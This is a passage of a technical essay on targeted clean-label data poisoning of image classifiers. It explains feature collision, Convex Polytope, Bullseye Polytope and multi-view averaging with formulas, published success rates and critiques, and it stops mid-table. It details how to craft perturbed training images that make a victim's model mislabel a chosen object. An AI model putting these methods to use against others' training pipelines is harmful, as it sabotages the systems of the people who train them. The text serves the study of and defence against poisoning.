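# Data poisoning that works on new photographs of one object

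## Targeted clean-label poisoning of image classifiers

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The models discussed here are image classifiers, programs that assign each photograph one label from a fixed list, such as "car", "frog" or "ship". To build one, a developer gathers a large set of labelled images, called a training set, and runs an optimisation procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs mostly match the labels. CIFAR-10, a dataset common in this research, has 50,000 small training images in ten classes and another 10,000 for testing. Industrial training sets are much larger and often come from the open web. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues note in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) that vetting the contents at that scale is often infeasible. Someone who can post pictures on the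 web can therefore sometimes get them into a training set.

In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) sort poisoning attacks by purpose. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy. Backdoor poisoning ties a wrong label to a visual pattern, such as a small patch, which the attacker must add to the image at test time. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify a specific input but leaves it working normally otherwise. The attacker chooses that input and usually also the wrong label, called the poison class.

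### The threat model

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label one particular car as a ship. The attacker makes poisons by slightly changing the pixels of ordinary ship photographs. Whoever labels the training set still sees a ship in each poison and correctly labels it "ship", which is why the attack is called clean-label. The attacker has to work this way because they can't control the labels. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues observe in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) that the job would be trivial with control of the labels, because the attacker could add the target's own photograph to the training set under the wrong label and the model would fit it along with everything else.

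Two quantities limit the attacker. The perturbation bound, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value of a poison. Common values are 8 and 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The poison budget is the number of poisons or their share of the training set, which is typically 1% or less.

The attacker does not alter the image that the trained model classifies. An adversarial example, by contrast, is a test image that the attacker alters to fool an already trained model. Shafahi and colleagues give face recognition at a staffed security desk as a case where nobody can tamper with the camera's input.

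Overall accuracy hardly changes, because the poisons are few, carry correct labels and are meant to change the model's output for only one target. In the main experiment of Shafahi and colleagues, accuracy on other test images started at 99.5% and fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and 0.4 at worst. A victim (the person or organisation that trains the model) who checks accuracy on trusted images would not notice the attack.

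How much the attacker knows varies between experiments. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, assume the attacker has the clean training data, the network design and the training procedure, so that they can measure the worst case. An attacker without access to the victim model has to train similar models, called surrogates, and hope that poisons made on them also work on the victim. An attack counts as successful only if the victim model outputs the poison class, not just any wrong label.

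### Features and the three training regimes

A modern image classifier has two parts. The first and much larger part, the feature extractor φ, turns an image into a vector of numbers, called its features. In Google's InceptionV3 network, this vector has 2,048 entries. The second part, a linear classifier, gives each class a score, which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The class with the highest score becomes the label. Each image is a point in feature space, where the boundary between two classes is flat, like a straight line in two dimensions or a plane in three.

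*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) defines three ways the victim can train these parts, and much of the later work uses its definitions. In linear transfer learning, the victim freezes a feature extractor pretrained on a large dataset and trains only the linear classifier on the new data. This is common where labelled images are scarce. In end-to-end transfer learning, or fine-tuning of the whole network, the victim starts from the same pretrained extractor but trains all the parameters. In training from scratch, the parameters start at random values and the network learns only from the victim's own training set, including the poisons.

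These regimes differ in what happens to the feature extractor φ after the attacker makes the poisons. If φ is frozen, an attacker who has a copy can compute exactly where each poison will sit in feature space. Under fine-tuning, φ changes during training, partly in response to the poisons. Under training from scratch, the final φ does not yet exist when the attacker makes the poisons.

### An optimisation inside another

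Let $x_t$ be the photograph of the target and $y_p$ the poison class. Let $f_\theta$ be the classifier with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ a loss, a number that is large when the classifier gives a low probability to the stated label. The training set has $n$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta_i$ to at most $k$ of them (for all the others $\delta_i=0$). The attacker's problem is then

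$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_{\theta^*(\delta)}(x_t),\,y_p\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^*(\delta)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The right-hand side is the victim's ordinary training. On the left-hand side, the attacker chooses perturbations within the bound ε so that the trained model labels $x_t$ as $y_p$. The target photograph appears only on the left because the victim never trains on it.

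Xu and colleagues note that the attacker's loss depends on the poisons only implicitly, through the solution of the victim's training problem. To decide whether to make a pixel of a poison lighter or darker, the attacker needs to know how a complete training run would end in either case. Early attacks on simpler, classical models solved this two-level problem, but they required an exact solution of the inner problem, the victim's training, according to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020). Training a deep network has no such solution. Its result also depends on the random starting values and the order of the images, neither of which the attacker knows.

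An attacker could in principle differentiate through the whole training run. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) estimated that this would take around 100,000 steps in their setting, with numerical error growing along the way. They instead differentiated through two steps and averaged the result over 24 surrogate networks at different stages of training, because poisons fitted to a single surrogate did not carry over to freshly initialised networks. Every practical attack on deep networks makes some such approximation. Gradient matching, a later method, makes the poisons push the parameters in the same direction as a mislabelled target would. The two earliest methods left the victim's training out of the calculation and worked on the features.

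### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues start from an ordinary image $b$ of the poison class and look for a poison $p$ that solves

$$p=\arg\min_{x}\ \|\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2 .$$

The first term pulls the poison's features towards those of the target, and the second keeps its pixels near the original, with $\beta$ setting the balance. The result still looks like $b$ to a person but is very close to the target in feature space. When the victim trains a linear classifier on the frozen extractor, the boundary has to shift to put the poison in its labelled class, and the target usually ends up on the same side because it is so close to the poison.

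They tested this on InceptionV3 with 900 training photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. For each of 1,099 test images, they made one poison image, added only that image to the training set and retrained the last layer. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong label, and the decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average. An earlier method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. The team attributes the perfect score partly to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit any poison image.

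One poison image was not enough when all layers were trained. In a small CIFAR-10 network, the decision boundary barely moved. Training instead changed the early layers so that the features of the poison (a frog, for example) moved back among those of other frogs, while the target airplane's features stayed among those of other airplanes. To prevent this separation, the team used 50 poisons and overlaid the target on each at 30% opacity. About 60% of attacks then succeeded when the target was a bird and the poison class was dog.

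These figures are mainly of historical interest. Schwarzschild and colleagues re-created the 50-poison experiment and got a success rate of 92%, but it dropped to 51% when they used the now usual optimiser and randomly cropped and flipped the training images. The original method sets no hard limit on changes to the pixels, and they found that it sometimes made a cat unrecognisable. In their standard test, with a frozen extractor known to the attacker and ε at 8, feature collision succeeded in 22% of trials. Xu and colleagues found a success rate of 28.4% on target images that clean models often get wrong during training, against 1.2% on those that clean models classify correctly throughout. Researchers still use the method as a test case for new defences, as in *SAGE* (2026), where the attacker again knows the extractor.

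### When the extractor is unknown

Feature collision depends on knowing the victim's feature extractor. Two equally accurate networks may represent the same images quite differently, so a poison that is close to the target in one feature space may be far from it in another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, first tried making each poison collide with the target in many surrogate networks at once. But a collision constrains every entry of a feature vector, which has hundreds or thousands of entries, and each additional network adds about as many constraints again. With so little freedom left, the optimisation tended to make parts of the target visible in the poison. In one case, photographs of hooks acquired the outline of a fish.

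Their alternative, Convex Polytope, drops the demand that any single poison be close to the target. Several poisons together should surround it. In exact terms, the target's features should be a weighted average of the poisons' features,

$$\phi(x_t)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j\,\phi(p_j),\qquad c_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j=1 .$$

The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the poisons. For two points this is the segment between them, and for three points that do not lie on a line it is the filled triangle. The attacker adjusts the poisons to shrink the gap between the two sides of the equation, summed over all the surrogates. The extra freedom comes from letting the weights $c_j$ differ from one surrogate to the next.

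The reason for choosing the hull is a small theorem. Write $z_j$ for the features of poison $j$ and $z_t$ for those of the target. A linear classifier gives class $i$ the score $w_i\cdot z+b_i$, so the lead of the poison class $p$ over class $i$ at a point $z$ is

$$d_i(z)=(w_p-w_i)\cdot z+(b_p-b_i).$$

If the classifier assigns every poison to $p$, then $d_i(z_j)>0$ for every poison $j$ and every other class $i$. Now let $z_t=\sum_j c_jz_j$ with weights as above. Because the weights sum to one, the constant term comes through unchanged, and

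$$d_i(z_t)=\sum_j c_j\,d_i(z_j)>0 ,$$

since an average of positive numbers is positive. The poison class leads at $z_t$ as well, so the target receives its label. The same holds for every other point in the hull.

In two dimensions, poisons at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) form a triangle that contains a target at (1, 1), because the target equals half of the first poison plus a quarter of each of the others. No straight line can have all three poisons on one side and the target on the other, even though the nearest poison is about 1.4 units from the target and the other two are about 3.2. A single poison at (1, 0.8) is only 0.2 units from the target, but the horizontal line at height 0.9 separates them, and a classifier with that boundary labels both correctly. The convex hull of one point is the point itself, so a single poison is guaranteed to work only if its features match the target's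 exactly. Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse, that for any target outside the hull, some linear classifier gives all the poisons one label and the target another.

The guarantee depends on two conditions. First, the victim's classifier must assign all the poisons to the poison class, which the team ensured by fine-tuning the model until it fitted its whole training set. Second, the target must lie inside the hull in the victim's feature space. The attacker can arrange this in the surrogates but cannot check it in a network they can't access. A target just outside the hull may still get the wrong label, but this is not guaranteed.

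In their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues tried to get each of 50 frog images classified as a ship, using five poisoned ship images per target in a fine-tuning set of 500 (1%). They made the poisons with 18 surrogate models of six designs and tested them on victim models of eight designs, two of which were not among the surrogates. When the victims' feature extractors were frozen, feature collision never succeeded more than 50% of the time on any victim, while Convex Polytope came close to 50% or exceeded it on most. When the whole network was fine-tuned, Convex Polytope almost always failed if the poisons surrounded the target only in the last layer's features. Making the poisons surround the target at several depths of the network raised success rates above 60% on victims whose design was among the surrogates, but the attack remained very difficult on GoogLeNet, whose design was not.

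The perturbation bound in these experiments was about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale, enough for visible noise. Schwarzschild and colleagues later limited both methods to 8 and gave the attacker one known network instead of eighteen surrogates. Each method then succeeded in 7% of trials on unfamiliar networks with frozen extractors. The polytope's advantage therefore seems to depend on either the looser bound or the many surrogates. The surrogates take a lot of computation. Aghakhani and colleagues measured about 17 hours of graphics-processor time to make one set of five poisons with the polytope method. Their own method, Bullseye Polytope, moves the target towards the middle of the hull.

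### The same photograph twice

In all these formulas $x_t$ is one fixed array of pixels. The attacker computes $\phi(x_t)$ and builds the poisons around that point, and the experimenter later tests the victim model on the same file. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, call this threat model "overly ideal". The convex-hull theorem covers only the features of $x_t$. A second photograph of the same car has different features, and the proof does not show that they lie inside the hull.

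Cinà and colleagues point to a 2017 formulation that did not make this assumption. The attacker optimises on one set of target samples and the experimenter tests on another, because an attacker cannot normally control the conditions in which a photograph is taken. That method was too slow for deep networks. Feature collision and Convex Polytope did work on deep networks, but each targeted a single image. For a car on a road, the attacker would therefore need to have, before the victim model exists, the exact photograph that it will later classify.

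## Why a poison made for one photograph can miss the next one

Two photographs of the same car can differ in angle, distance, lighting, background and camera. These differences are the car's acquisition variation, which excludes changes to the car itself, such as new paint, and differences between one car and another. To measure how well an attack works across these differences, researchers replace the single target photograph with a distribution of views. Chen, Dutta and colleagues (2024) do this in *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?*, an early version of *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*.

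Let $\mathcal V$ be the distribution of views of the target object. The attacker holds a few known views $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(m)}$ from $\mathcal V$ and would like to solve

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal V}\Big[\ell\big(f_{\theta^*(\delta)}(x),\,y_p\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta^*(\delta)$ is again the result of the victim's training on the poisoned data. The only change from the earlier formula is that an average over all views has taken the place of the loss on one photograph. The success rate for this object is

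$$S=\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal V}\big[f_{\theta^*(\delta)}(x)=y_p\big].$$

Nobody can photograph a car in every possible way, so experimenters estimate $S$ from held-out views. The known views serve as the attacker's training data and the held-out views as test data, so an attack can overfit the known views just as a classifier can overfit its training images.

Success on the known image is a different quantity from $S$. For one target and one victim model, the attack either works or fails, so a published rate of 60% means that 60 of every 100 attacks worked. $S$ is a separate rate for each car, so an average of 50% over several cars could mean that the victim model mislabels every car from half of all angles, or that it mislabels half of the cars from every angle.

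The value of $S$ also depends on the choice of $\mathcal V$. Aghakhani and colleagues want the distribution to cover lighting, angle and the other unpredictable conditions of real photography. Photographs of a car rotating in place mainly cover changes in angle. Chen and colleagues describe a stop sign seen by a self-driving car, where distance and background also vary. A high success rate on the rotating car would not establish that the attack succeeds as often on the road.

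### A boundary that moves in one place

In the first case, a victim trains a linear classifier on a frozen feature extractor φ. When the car turns, some of its parts come into view and others disappear, so φ returns a different vector. A good extractor puts the features of most car photographs on the same side of the boundary, but those features still differ. The poisons move the boundary near the features of the known view, but elsewhere the clean images determine its position. If the boundary moved far into the region of car features, it would misclassify many of the 5,000 car training images in CIFAR-10 and raise the training loss.

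Suppose, for example, that a feature vector has only two entries, $x$ and $y$. The target car's features trace a circle of radius 2 as the car makes a full turn, so the view at angle $\alpha$ has features $(2\cos\alpha,\ 2\sin\alpha)$. The clean cars in the training set fill the area from $x=-3$ to $x=1.6$ and from $y=-3$ to $y=3$, and the clean ships begin at $x=3$. A vertical boundary halfway between the two classes, at $x=2.3$, classifies every view of the target correctly.

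The attacker knows only the view at $\alpha=0$, whose features are (2, 0), and places three poisons at (1.8, 0.4), (1.8, −0.4) and (2.4, 0). Their average is (2, 0), so the known view is in the middle of their convex hull. The gap between the classes now runs from $x=1.6$ to $x=1.8$, and a boundary halfway across it is at $x=1.7$.

The classifier now labels the known view "ship", along with every view where $2\cos\alpha>1.7$, or up to about 32 degrees in either direction. That is 64 of 360 degrees, so if all angles are equally likely, $S$ is about 18%, even though the attack on the known image succeeded. Beyond about 37 degrees, the target's features lie among those of the clean cars. By the convex-hull theorem, any linear classifier that labels all the clean cars correctly must also label these views "car".

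The lead of the poison class gives the condition for any number of dimensions. Let $z_t$ be the features of the known view and $z'$ those of another view, and let $w_p$ and $w_c$ be the classifier's weights for the poison class and the true class. The lead of the poison class over the true class at the new view is

$$d(z')=d(z_t)+(w_p-w_c)\cdot(z'-z_t).$$

The first term is the attack's lead at the known view, and the second is how much that lead grows or shrinks when the view changes. Movement parallel to the boundary does not change the lead, while movement towards the true class reduces it. In the example, the lead at the known view is 0.3, and a turn of 32 degrees reduces it to zero.

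Real feature vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, so a few thousand clean photographs of cars may not surround a new view as completely as they do in two dimensions. If the victim trains the whole network, the extractor also changes, and a similar argument applies to the parameters. A training step on a poison makes the wrong label more likely for a given photograph only if training on that photograph with the wrong label would move the parameters in a similar direction. A photograph of the car's rear may move them in a different direction from one of its front.

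### Tests from other angles

In a preliminary experiment, Chen and colleagues checked how far the effect of one known view extends. They made poisons from a single view of a car and tested the victim model on nine views from all round it, then repeated this for different known angles. The attack succeeded mostly in the range of angles that contained the known view, with low success rates in the other ranges, as the two-dimensional example predicts. Nine test views are too few to show how sharply the effect ends.

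In Aghakhani and colleagues' tests with frozen extractors, poisons made from one view of a car still succeeded on roughly a third of the unseen views, although they write that single-image attacks are "ineffective" against the variations of real photography. Two views of a car may share its colour and much of its outline, and by the formula for $d(z')$, the wrong label persists if the features change mainly along the boundary or if the lead at the known view is large. Some views of an object may also change label more easily than others, as Xu and colleagues found for different target images.

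### Cropping and flipping the one photograph

An attacker with a single photograph can try to make the poisons work on new ones by using software to crop, flip or shift the photograph, then making the poisons against all the variants. Developers of image classifiers routinely alter training images in this way so that a model does not depend on an object's exact position. They call this data augmentation.

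Chen and colleagues augmented the target photographs while making poisons with standard gradient matching, and the attack succeeded less often than the unmodified version. Their explanation is that the digital variants contain changes that do not occur between real photographs of the object, and that part of the poisons' effect is wasted on those changes.

The explanation is plausible for crops and shifts. In the team's training runs, augmentation flips an image from left to right half of the time, adds a four-pixel border and crops a random square of the original size. On an image 32 pixels wide, this shifts the car by at most an eighth of the width and reveals no hidden part of it. A victim model trained with the same augmentation has also learned to give such variants the same label, so they may add little information beyond the original photograph.

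This explanation fits flips less well. Most cars are nearly symmetrical, so a mirrored photograph of a car's left side looks much like a real photograph of its right side. If the attacker used flips, some of the digital variants did resemble views that the test could include. In that case, a simpler explanation for the decline might be that the same number of poisons had to work for more versions of the target. Chen and colleagues tested only one attack and did not run an experiment that separates the two explanations.

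The result is about augmenting the target photographs. Augmenting the poisons has a different purpose, to keep them effective when the victim crops and flips the training images. In their own attack, Chen and colleagues augment the poisons but not the target photographs.

### Why simulated views work for altered objects

Simulation has worked much better for adversarial examples, where the attacker alters the test image itself. These attacks had the same weakness at first. An altered image that fooled a classifier as a file often stopped fooling it when someone printed it and photographed it from another angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a remedy called expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal T$ of transformations $\tau$, such as rotations, changes of brightness and camera noise,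 and looks for an altered input $x'$ that works well on average over all of them:

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mathcal T}\Big[\log P\big(y\mid\tau(x')\big)-\lambda\,d\big(\tau(x'),\tau(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ is the label the attacker wants, and $d$ measures the visible difference between the original and the altered version after both undergo the same transformation. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts. At each optimisation step, the program draws a new sample of transformations and adjusts $x'$ to improve the average over the sample.

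Athalye and colleagues first applied the method to 1,000 flat images, with rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, rescaling, shifts, noise and changes of brightness. The classifier gave the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time on average when the images went through new random transformations of the same kinds. For solid objects, they optimised the surface pattern of a three-dimensional computer model. They used a rendering program that could show the model from any side, at varying distances and against varying backgrounds, and that let them trace each pixel of a rendered image back to a point on the surface. Across 200 combinations of object and wrong label, the classifier gave the chosen label 83.4% of the time on average.

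They then added lighting, camera noise and printing errors to the simulation, had two of the objects made on a colour 3D printer, and took 100 photographs of each while walking round it. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82% of photographs and recognised it correctly in only 2%. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59% of its photographs. The attack worked in most of the photographs even though the team called the simulation a "crude approximation" of real photography. The method gives no guarantee for conditions outside the chosen distribution, and a wider distribution generally requires a more visible change to the object.

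A recent projector attack succeeded more often from new positions when it was optimised over more views. Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, project a faint pattern of light onto an object so that a classifier mislabels photographs of it. They photograph the scene from 18 positions, build a simulation from these photographs and optimise the pattern over several simulated views at once. On three scenes, they varied only the number of views used in the optimisation and then photographed the objects from new positions. The classifiers gave the chosen wrong label in 10.2% of cases with one view, 20.7% with five and 51.5% with all 18. They gave a wrong label of any kind in 50.7% of cases with one view and 90.9% with 18.

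In both of these attacks, the attacker's pattern is on the object, so photographs of the object contain it. A poisoning attacker leaves the car untouched, so the victim model has to misclassify the car as it ordinarily looks, and from a new angle it may look very different from the known view. The attackers in the two pattern attacks also had access to classifiers that were already trained, so they could calculate how each change to the pattern would affect the output in each simulated view, whereas the effect of a poison depends on a training run that has not yet happened.

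The attackers also face different limits. Someone who prints a turtle can cover a wider range of views by making its pattern more conspicuous. In a poisoning attack with a fixed perturbation bound and a fixed number of poisons, the same small changes to the training data have to work for every additional variant of the target.

The simulations also differed greatly. A three-dimensional model of a turtle includes its back and underside, and Han and colleagues reconstructed their scenes from photographs taken at 18 positions. Cropping a photograph of a car's front cannot show its rear. The augmentation experiment is therefore evidence against making variants of one photograph by cropping and flipping it. It does not test an attacker who can render the car from every side using a three-dimensional model, or one who takes more photographs.

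## Aiming at the average features of several photographs

An attacker who has photographed the car from several sides could make separate poisons for each view, but would then need more poisons as the number of views grows or have fewer for each view. Aghakhani and colleagues instead made a single small set of poisons aimed at the average of the views' features. They built this on Bullseye Polytope, their method for a single target photograph, which corrects a weakness in Convex Polytope.

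### Moving the target to the middle of the hull

Convex Polytope's loss is the gap between the target's features and the convex hull of the poisons' features. Once the target crosses into the hull, the loss is zero and the optimisation stops moving it further in. Aghakhani and colleagues argue that the target therefore tends to stay close to the edge, and that a small difference between the surrogate's features and the victim's can put it outside again.

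The weights in the convex combination show how close the target is to the edge. In the earlier triangle of poisons at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the weights for the target at (1, 1) are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, respectively. The target's distance from any side is the weight of the opposite corner times that corner's distance from the side. The corner (4, 0) is 4 units from its opposite side and has a weight of 1/4, so the target is 1 unit from that side. If the weight fell to zero, the target would lie on the side.

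Convex Polytope starts with equal weights, but the team observed that they became uneven from the very beginning, because each update favoured the poisons that were already closest to the target. Bullseye Polytope stops searching for weights and fixes all of them at $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of poisons. With $R$ surrogate models, whose feature extractors are $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_R$, the attacker solves

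$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{2R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{\Big\|\phi_r(x_t)-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\phi_r(p_j)\Big\|^2}{\|\phi_r(x_t)\|^2}.$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the target and the average of the poisons. The denominator puts the surrogate networks on a common scale, so that one with large feature values does not dominate the sum. The loss now keeps falling until the target is at the poisons' average. When the victim fine-tunes the whole network, the attacker sums the same loss over several layers, as in Convex Polytope.

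The centre of mass is not always the point farthest from the edges. In the triangle, it is at about (1.33, 1.33), 0.94 units from the longest side and so slightly nearer to an edge than the original target was. But equal weights do ensure that every poison contributes.

They also save computation. Convex Polytope took roughly 17 hours to make five poisons, and about 15 of those hours went to searching for weights. Aghakhani and colleagues found that 4,000 steps took 1,002 minutes with Convex Polytope and 47 with Bullseye Polytope.

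### The test with unequal weights

Bullseye Polytope's equal weights also raised the average success rate on a single target photograph by 18.25 percentage points over Convex Polytope when the victim fine-tuned the whole network. The gain grew to 26.75 points when the team averaged the poisons' features over three random draws of dropout at every step. Dropout switches off random parts of a surrogate, so the same image gets slightly different features each time. With frozen extractors, the version with averaging gained 7.44 points over Convex Polytope, averaged over the course of the optimisation.

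In the slides of a talk, Aghakhani and colleagues ask whether the improvement comes from centring the target or from a simpler problem that the computer can solve better. To find out, they ran the attack with nine other sets of fixed positive weights, each set adding up to one. Like Bullseye Polytope, these variants skip the search for weights, but they place the target off centre.

They ranked the sets by entropy, $H=-\sum_j c_j\log_2 c_j$, which is zero when one poison has all the weight and highest when the weights are equal, at $\log_2 5\approx 2.32$ for five poisons. Sets with higher entropy generally had higher success rates, especially on victim models whose design was not among the surrogates. The weights found by Convex Polytope had an average entropy of about 1.70. The test therefore supports centring as a cause of the improvement, beyond the benefit of fixing the weights.

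Two other results suggest that centring is only part of the explanation. In the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, where the attacker knows the victim's frozen extractor exactly, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85% of trials and Convex Polytope in 33%. The surrogate and the victim's extractor were identical, so a difference between them cannot explain that gap. Convex Polytope may have failed to get the target into the hull, or the victim's classifier may not have fitted every poison. When the surrogates and the victim's extractor had no training images in common, Aghakhani and colleagues found that the two methods performed almost equally, each succeeding 20 to 25% of the time.

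Five points span at most four dimensions, so their hull has no thickness in most directions of a feature space with several hundred dimensions. Picturing the target deep inside a solid shape is therefore also misleading. Almost any shift between the surrogate and victim models moves the target out of the hull, whether it started in the middle or near an edge. The attack can then work only because a target just outside the hull may still get the poisons' label.

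Equal weights might help for a simpler statistical reason, which Aghakhani and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose each poison's features in the victim model differ from what the attacker intended by an independent random error of variance $\tau^2$. The weighted average of the poisons then has an error of variance $\tau^2\sum_j c_j^2$, which is smallest when the weights are equal. This variance is $0.2\,\tau^2$ for five equal weights and $0.4\,\tau^2$ for one weight of 0.6 and four of 0.1, whose entropy of 1.77 is close to Convex Polytope's average. This would explain why success rose with entropy, although errors that all the poisons share would not average out.

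### Replacing the target with a mean

To attack an object instead of one photograph, Aghakhani and colleagues change a single term. Where the attacker has $N$ known views $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(N)}$, the target's feature vector $\phi_r(x_t)$ gives way to the mean

$$\bar z_r=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\phi_r\big(x^{(n)}\big),$$

and the attacker makes the poisons' average match $\bar z_r$ in every surrogate. With one known view, this is the single-target attack again.

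The attacker averages the photographs' features rather than their pixels. Averaging the pixels of ten photographs of a turning car would produce a blur, whose features may be nothing like those of a car. The mean of the features is a point in feature space, and there may be no photograph with exactly those features.

The number of poisons does not depend on $N$. The team used five poisons for one known view and five for ten, within the same perturbation bound. In both cases, the optimisation adjusts the pixels of the five poisons and has the same number of conditions to satisfy, because each surrogate supplies one mean vector regardless of how many views are averaged. If each poison or group of poisons had to match a separate view, each new photograph would add conditions.

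### The kernel-mean and Deep Sets arguments

Aghakhani and colleagues give two theoretical arguments for working with means. One comes from kernel mean embedding, a statistical technique that represents a whole probability distribution by the average of a feature map over it. If the feature map is rich enough, two distributions have the same average only if they are identical. Statisticians call such a map, or the kernel that defines it, characteristic. The team treats a deep network's feature extractor as a powerful map of this kind. Under this assumption, poisons whose mean matches that of the known views match the distribution of views as closely as possible, including views the attacker has never seen.

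The feature map determines how much information about a distribution is preserved in the mean of its features. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016), a review of the field, gives several examples. If the map leaves its input unchanged, the mean preserves only the distribution's average. With a second-degree polynomial map, it also preserves how the entries vary and how they vary together. With a Gaussian kernel, which corresponds to infinitely many features, it preserves all the information about the distribution.

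A network's feature vector has a fixed, finite length, so different distributions over a large collection of images can have the same mean features. By Radon's theorem, any $d+2$ points in $d$ dimensions can be divided into two groups whose convex hulls share a point. For a network with 2,048 features, any 2,050 images therefore contain two separate groups that have the same mean features when suitably weighted. For example, a feature that is −1 in one view and +1 in another has a mean of zero, the same as if it were zero in both views.

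The argument would also rule out a loss of zero in a clean-label attack. If the extractor were characteristic, the poisons and the views could have the same mean only if the poisons were the views themselves, which are photographs of the car. In a clean-label attack, the poisons are slightly altered photographs of ships or frogs. The attack can reach a loss of zero only because the extractor gives the same mean to quite different sets of images.

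The other argument uses a theorem that Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proved about functions whose input is a set. If the order of the elements makes no difference to the output $f$, then

$$f(X)=\rho\Big(\sum_{x\in X}\phi(x)\Big)$$

for suitable functions $\rho$ and $\phi$. They proved this for elements from a countable collection, and for uncountable collections only when the sets have a fixed size. Digital images are countable, so the theorem covers them.

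Aghakhani and colleagues apply the theorem to the victim's training. They hold the clean data fixed and treat the trained model's output for the target as a function of the set of poisons. Training shuffles its images, so the order of the poisons should not matter (strictly, this is true of the average over random shuffles, since the result of a single run does depend on the order). The theorem then implies that the output depends on the poisons only through the sum, or equivalently the mean, of some features of each. They conclude that aiming at the mean with equal weights is "arguably without loss of generality".

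The argument has a gap because the theorem only establishes that some suitable $\phi$ exists, and the one in its proof is nothing like an image classifier's feature extractor. *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) gives the construction for countable collections, which numbers every possible element and has $\phi$ map element number $c$ to $4^{-c}$. The set of elements 1 and 3 then has the sum 1/4 + 1/64, or 0.101 in base 4, and the positions of the ones show which elements it contains. Because the sum encodes the entire set, $\rho$ can compute any function of the set from it. Writing the output as a function of this sum therefore places no restriction on how the poisons affect the victim.

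Wagstaff and colleagues also show that a sum of this kind can require a $\phi$ that jumps at every point, which no neural network can represent. If $\phi$ and $\rho$ have to be continuous, the sum needs at least $M$ entries to represent every continuous function of $M$ real numbers. A feature vector with hundreds of entries seems long enough for five poisons, although images are far more complicated than single numbers. The choice of $\phi$ is a much bigger difficulty than the length of the vector.

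Convex Polytope's loss also stays the same if the attacker reorders the poisons, because each weight moves with its poison. The theorem applies to both methods, so it is not a reason to prefer equal weights.

In an appendix, Aghakhani and colleagues concede that their use of Deep Sets is "not a formal theorem statement", because the network's $\phi$ may differ from the one the theorem needs. They believe it would be a reasonable approximation if $\phi$ were part of the optimisation, but the attacker changes only the poisons, and the surrogates learned their features to classify images. The evidence for equal weights is therefore the experiment with nine alternatives, while support for averaging the views has to come from tests on held-out views.

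### How far a new view is from the mean

Some of what the mean does follows from the objective by short calculations, which Aghakhani and colleagues do not make. Write $z_1,\dots,z_N$ for the features of the known views in one network, $\bar z$ for their mean, and $a$ for any point at which the attacker might aim. Since $a-z_n=(a-\bar z)+(\bar z-z_n)$, squaring and averaging over the views gives

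$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\|a-z_n\|^2=\|a-\bar z\|^2+\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\|z_n-\bar z\|^2 .$$

The cross term vanishes because the differences $\bar z-z_n$ add up to zero. The last term is the spread of the views around their mean, which the attacker cannot change by moving $a$. Reducing the squared distance between the poisons' average and $\bar z$ therefore reduces the average squared distance to the known views by exactly the same amount. The multi-target objective thus takes all the views into account, even though they enter it only through their mean.

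The same identity, applied to poisons instead of views, shows how Bullseye Polytope differs from feature collision. A collision attack with several poisons minimises their average squared distance to the target, which equals the squared distance from the poisons' mean to the target plus the poisons' spread around that mean. Bullseye Polytope minimises only the first term, so its poisons can stay far apart and closer to their original images. Zhu and colleagues had described the collision attack as Convex Polytope with equal weights, but Aghakhani and colleagues correct that description.

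The next calculation concerns a view that the attacker does not have. Suppose that the known views and the new view $z'$ are independent draws from the same distribution, with true mean $\mu$ and total variance $\sigma^2=\mathbb E\|z-\mu\|^2$. The mean of $N$ independent draws has variance $\sigma^2/N$, so

$$\mathbb E\|z'-\bar z\|^2=\mathbb E\|z'-\mu\|^2+\mathbb E\|\bar z-\mu\|^2=\sigma^2\Big(1+\frac1N\Big).$$

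With a single known view this is $2\sigma^2$. Half comes from the new view's deviation from the average, and half from the deviation of the view the attacker aimed at. Using more known views reduces only the second half.

| Known views | Expected squared distance to a new view | Share of the possible reduction |
|---|---|---|
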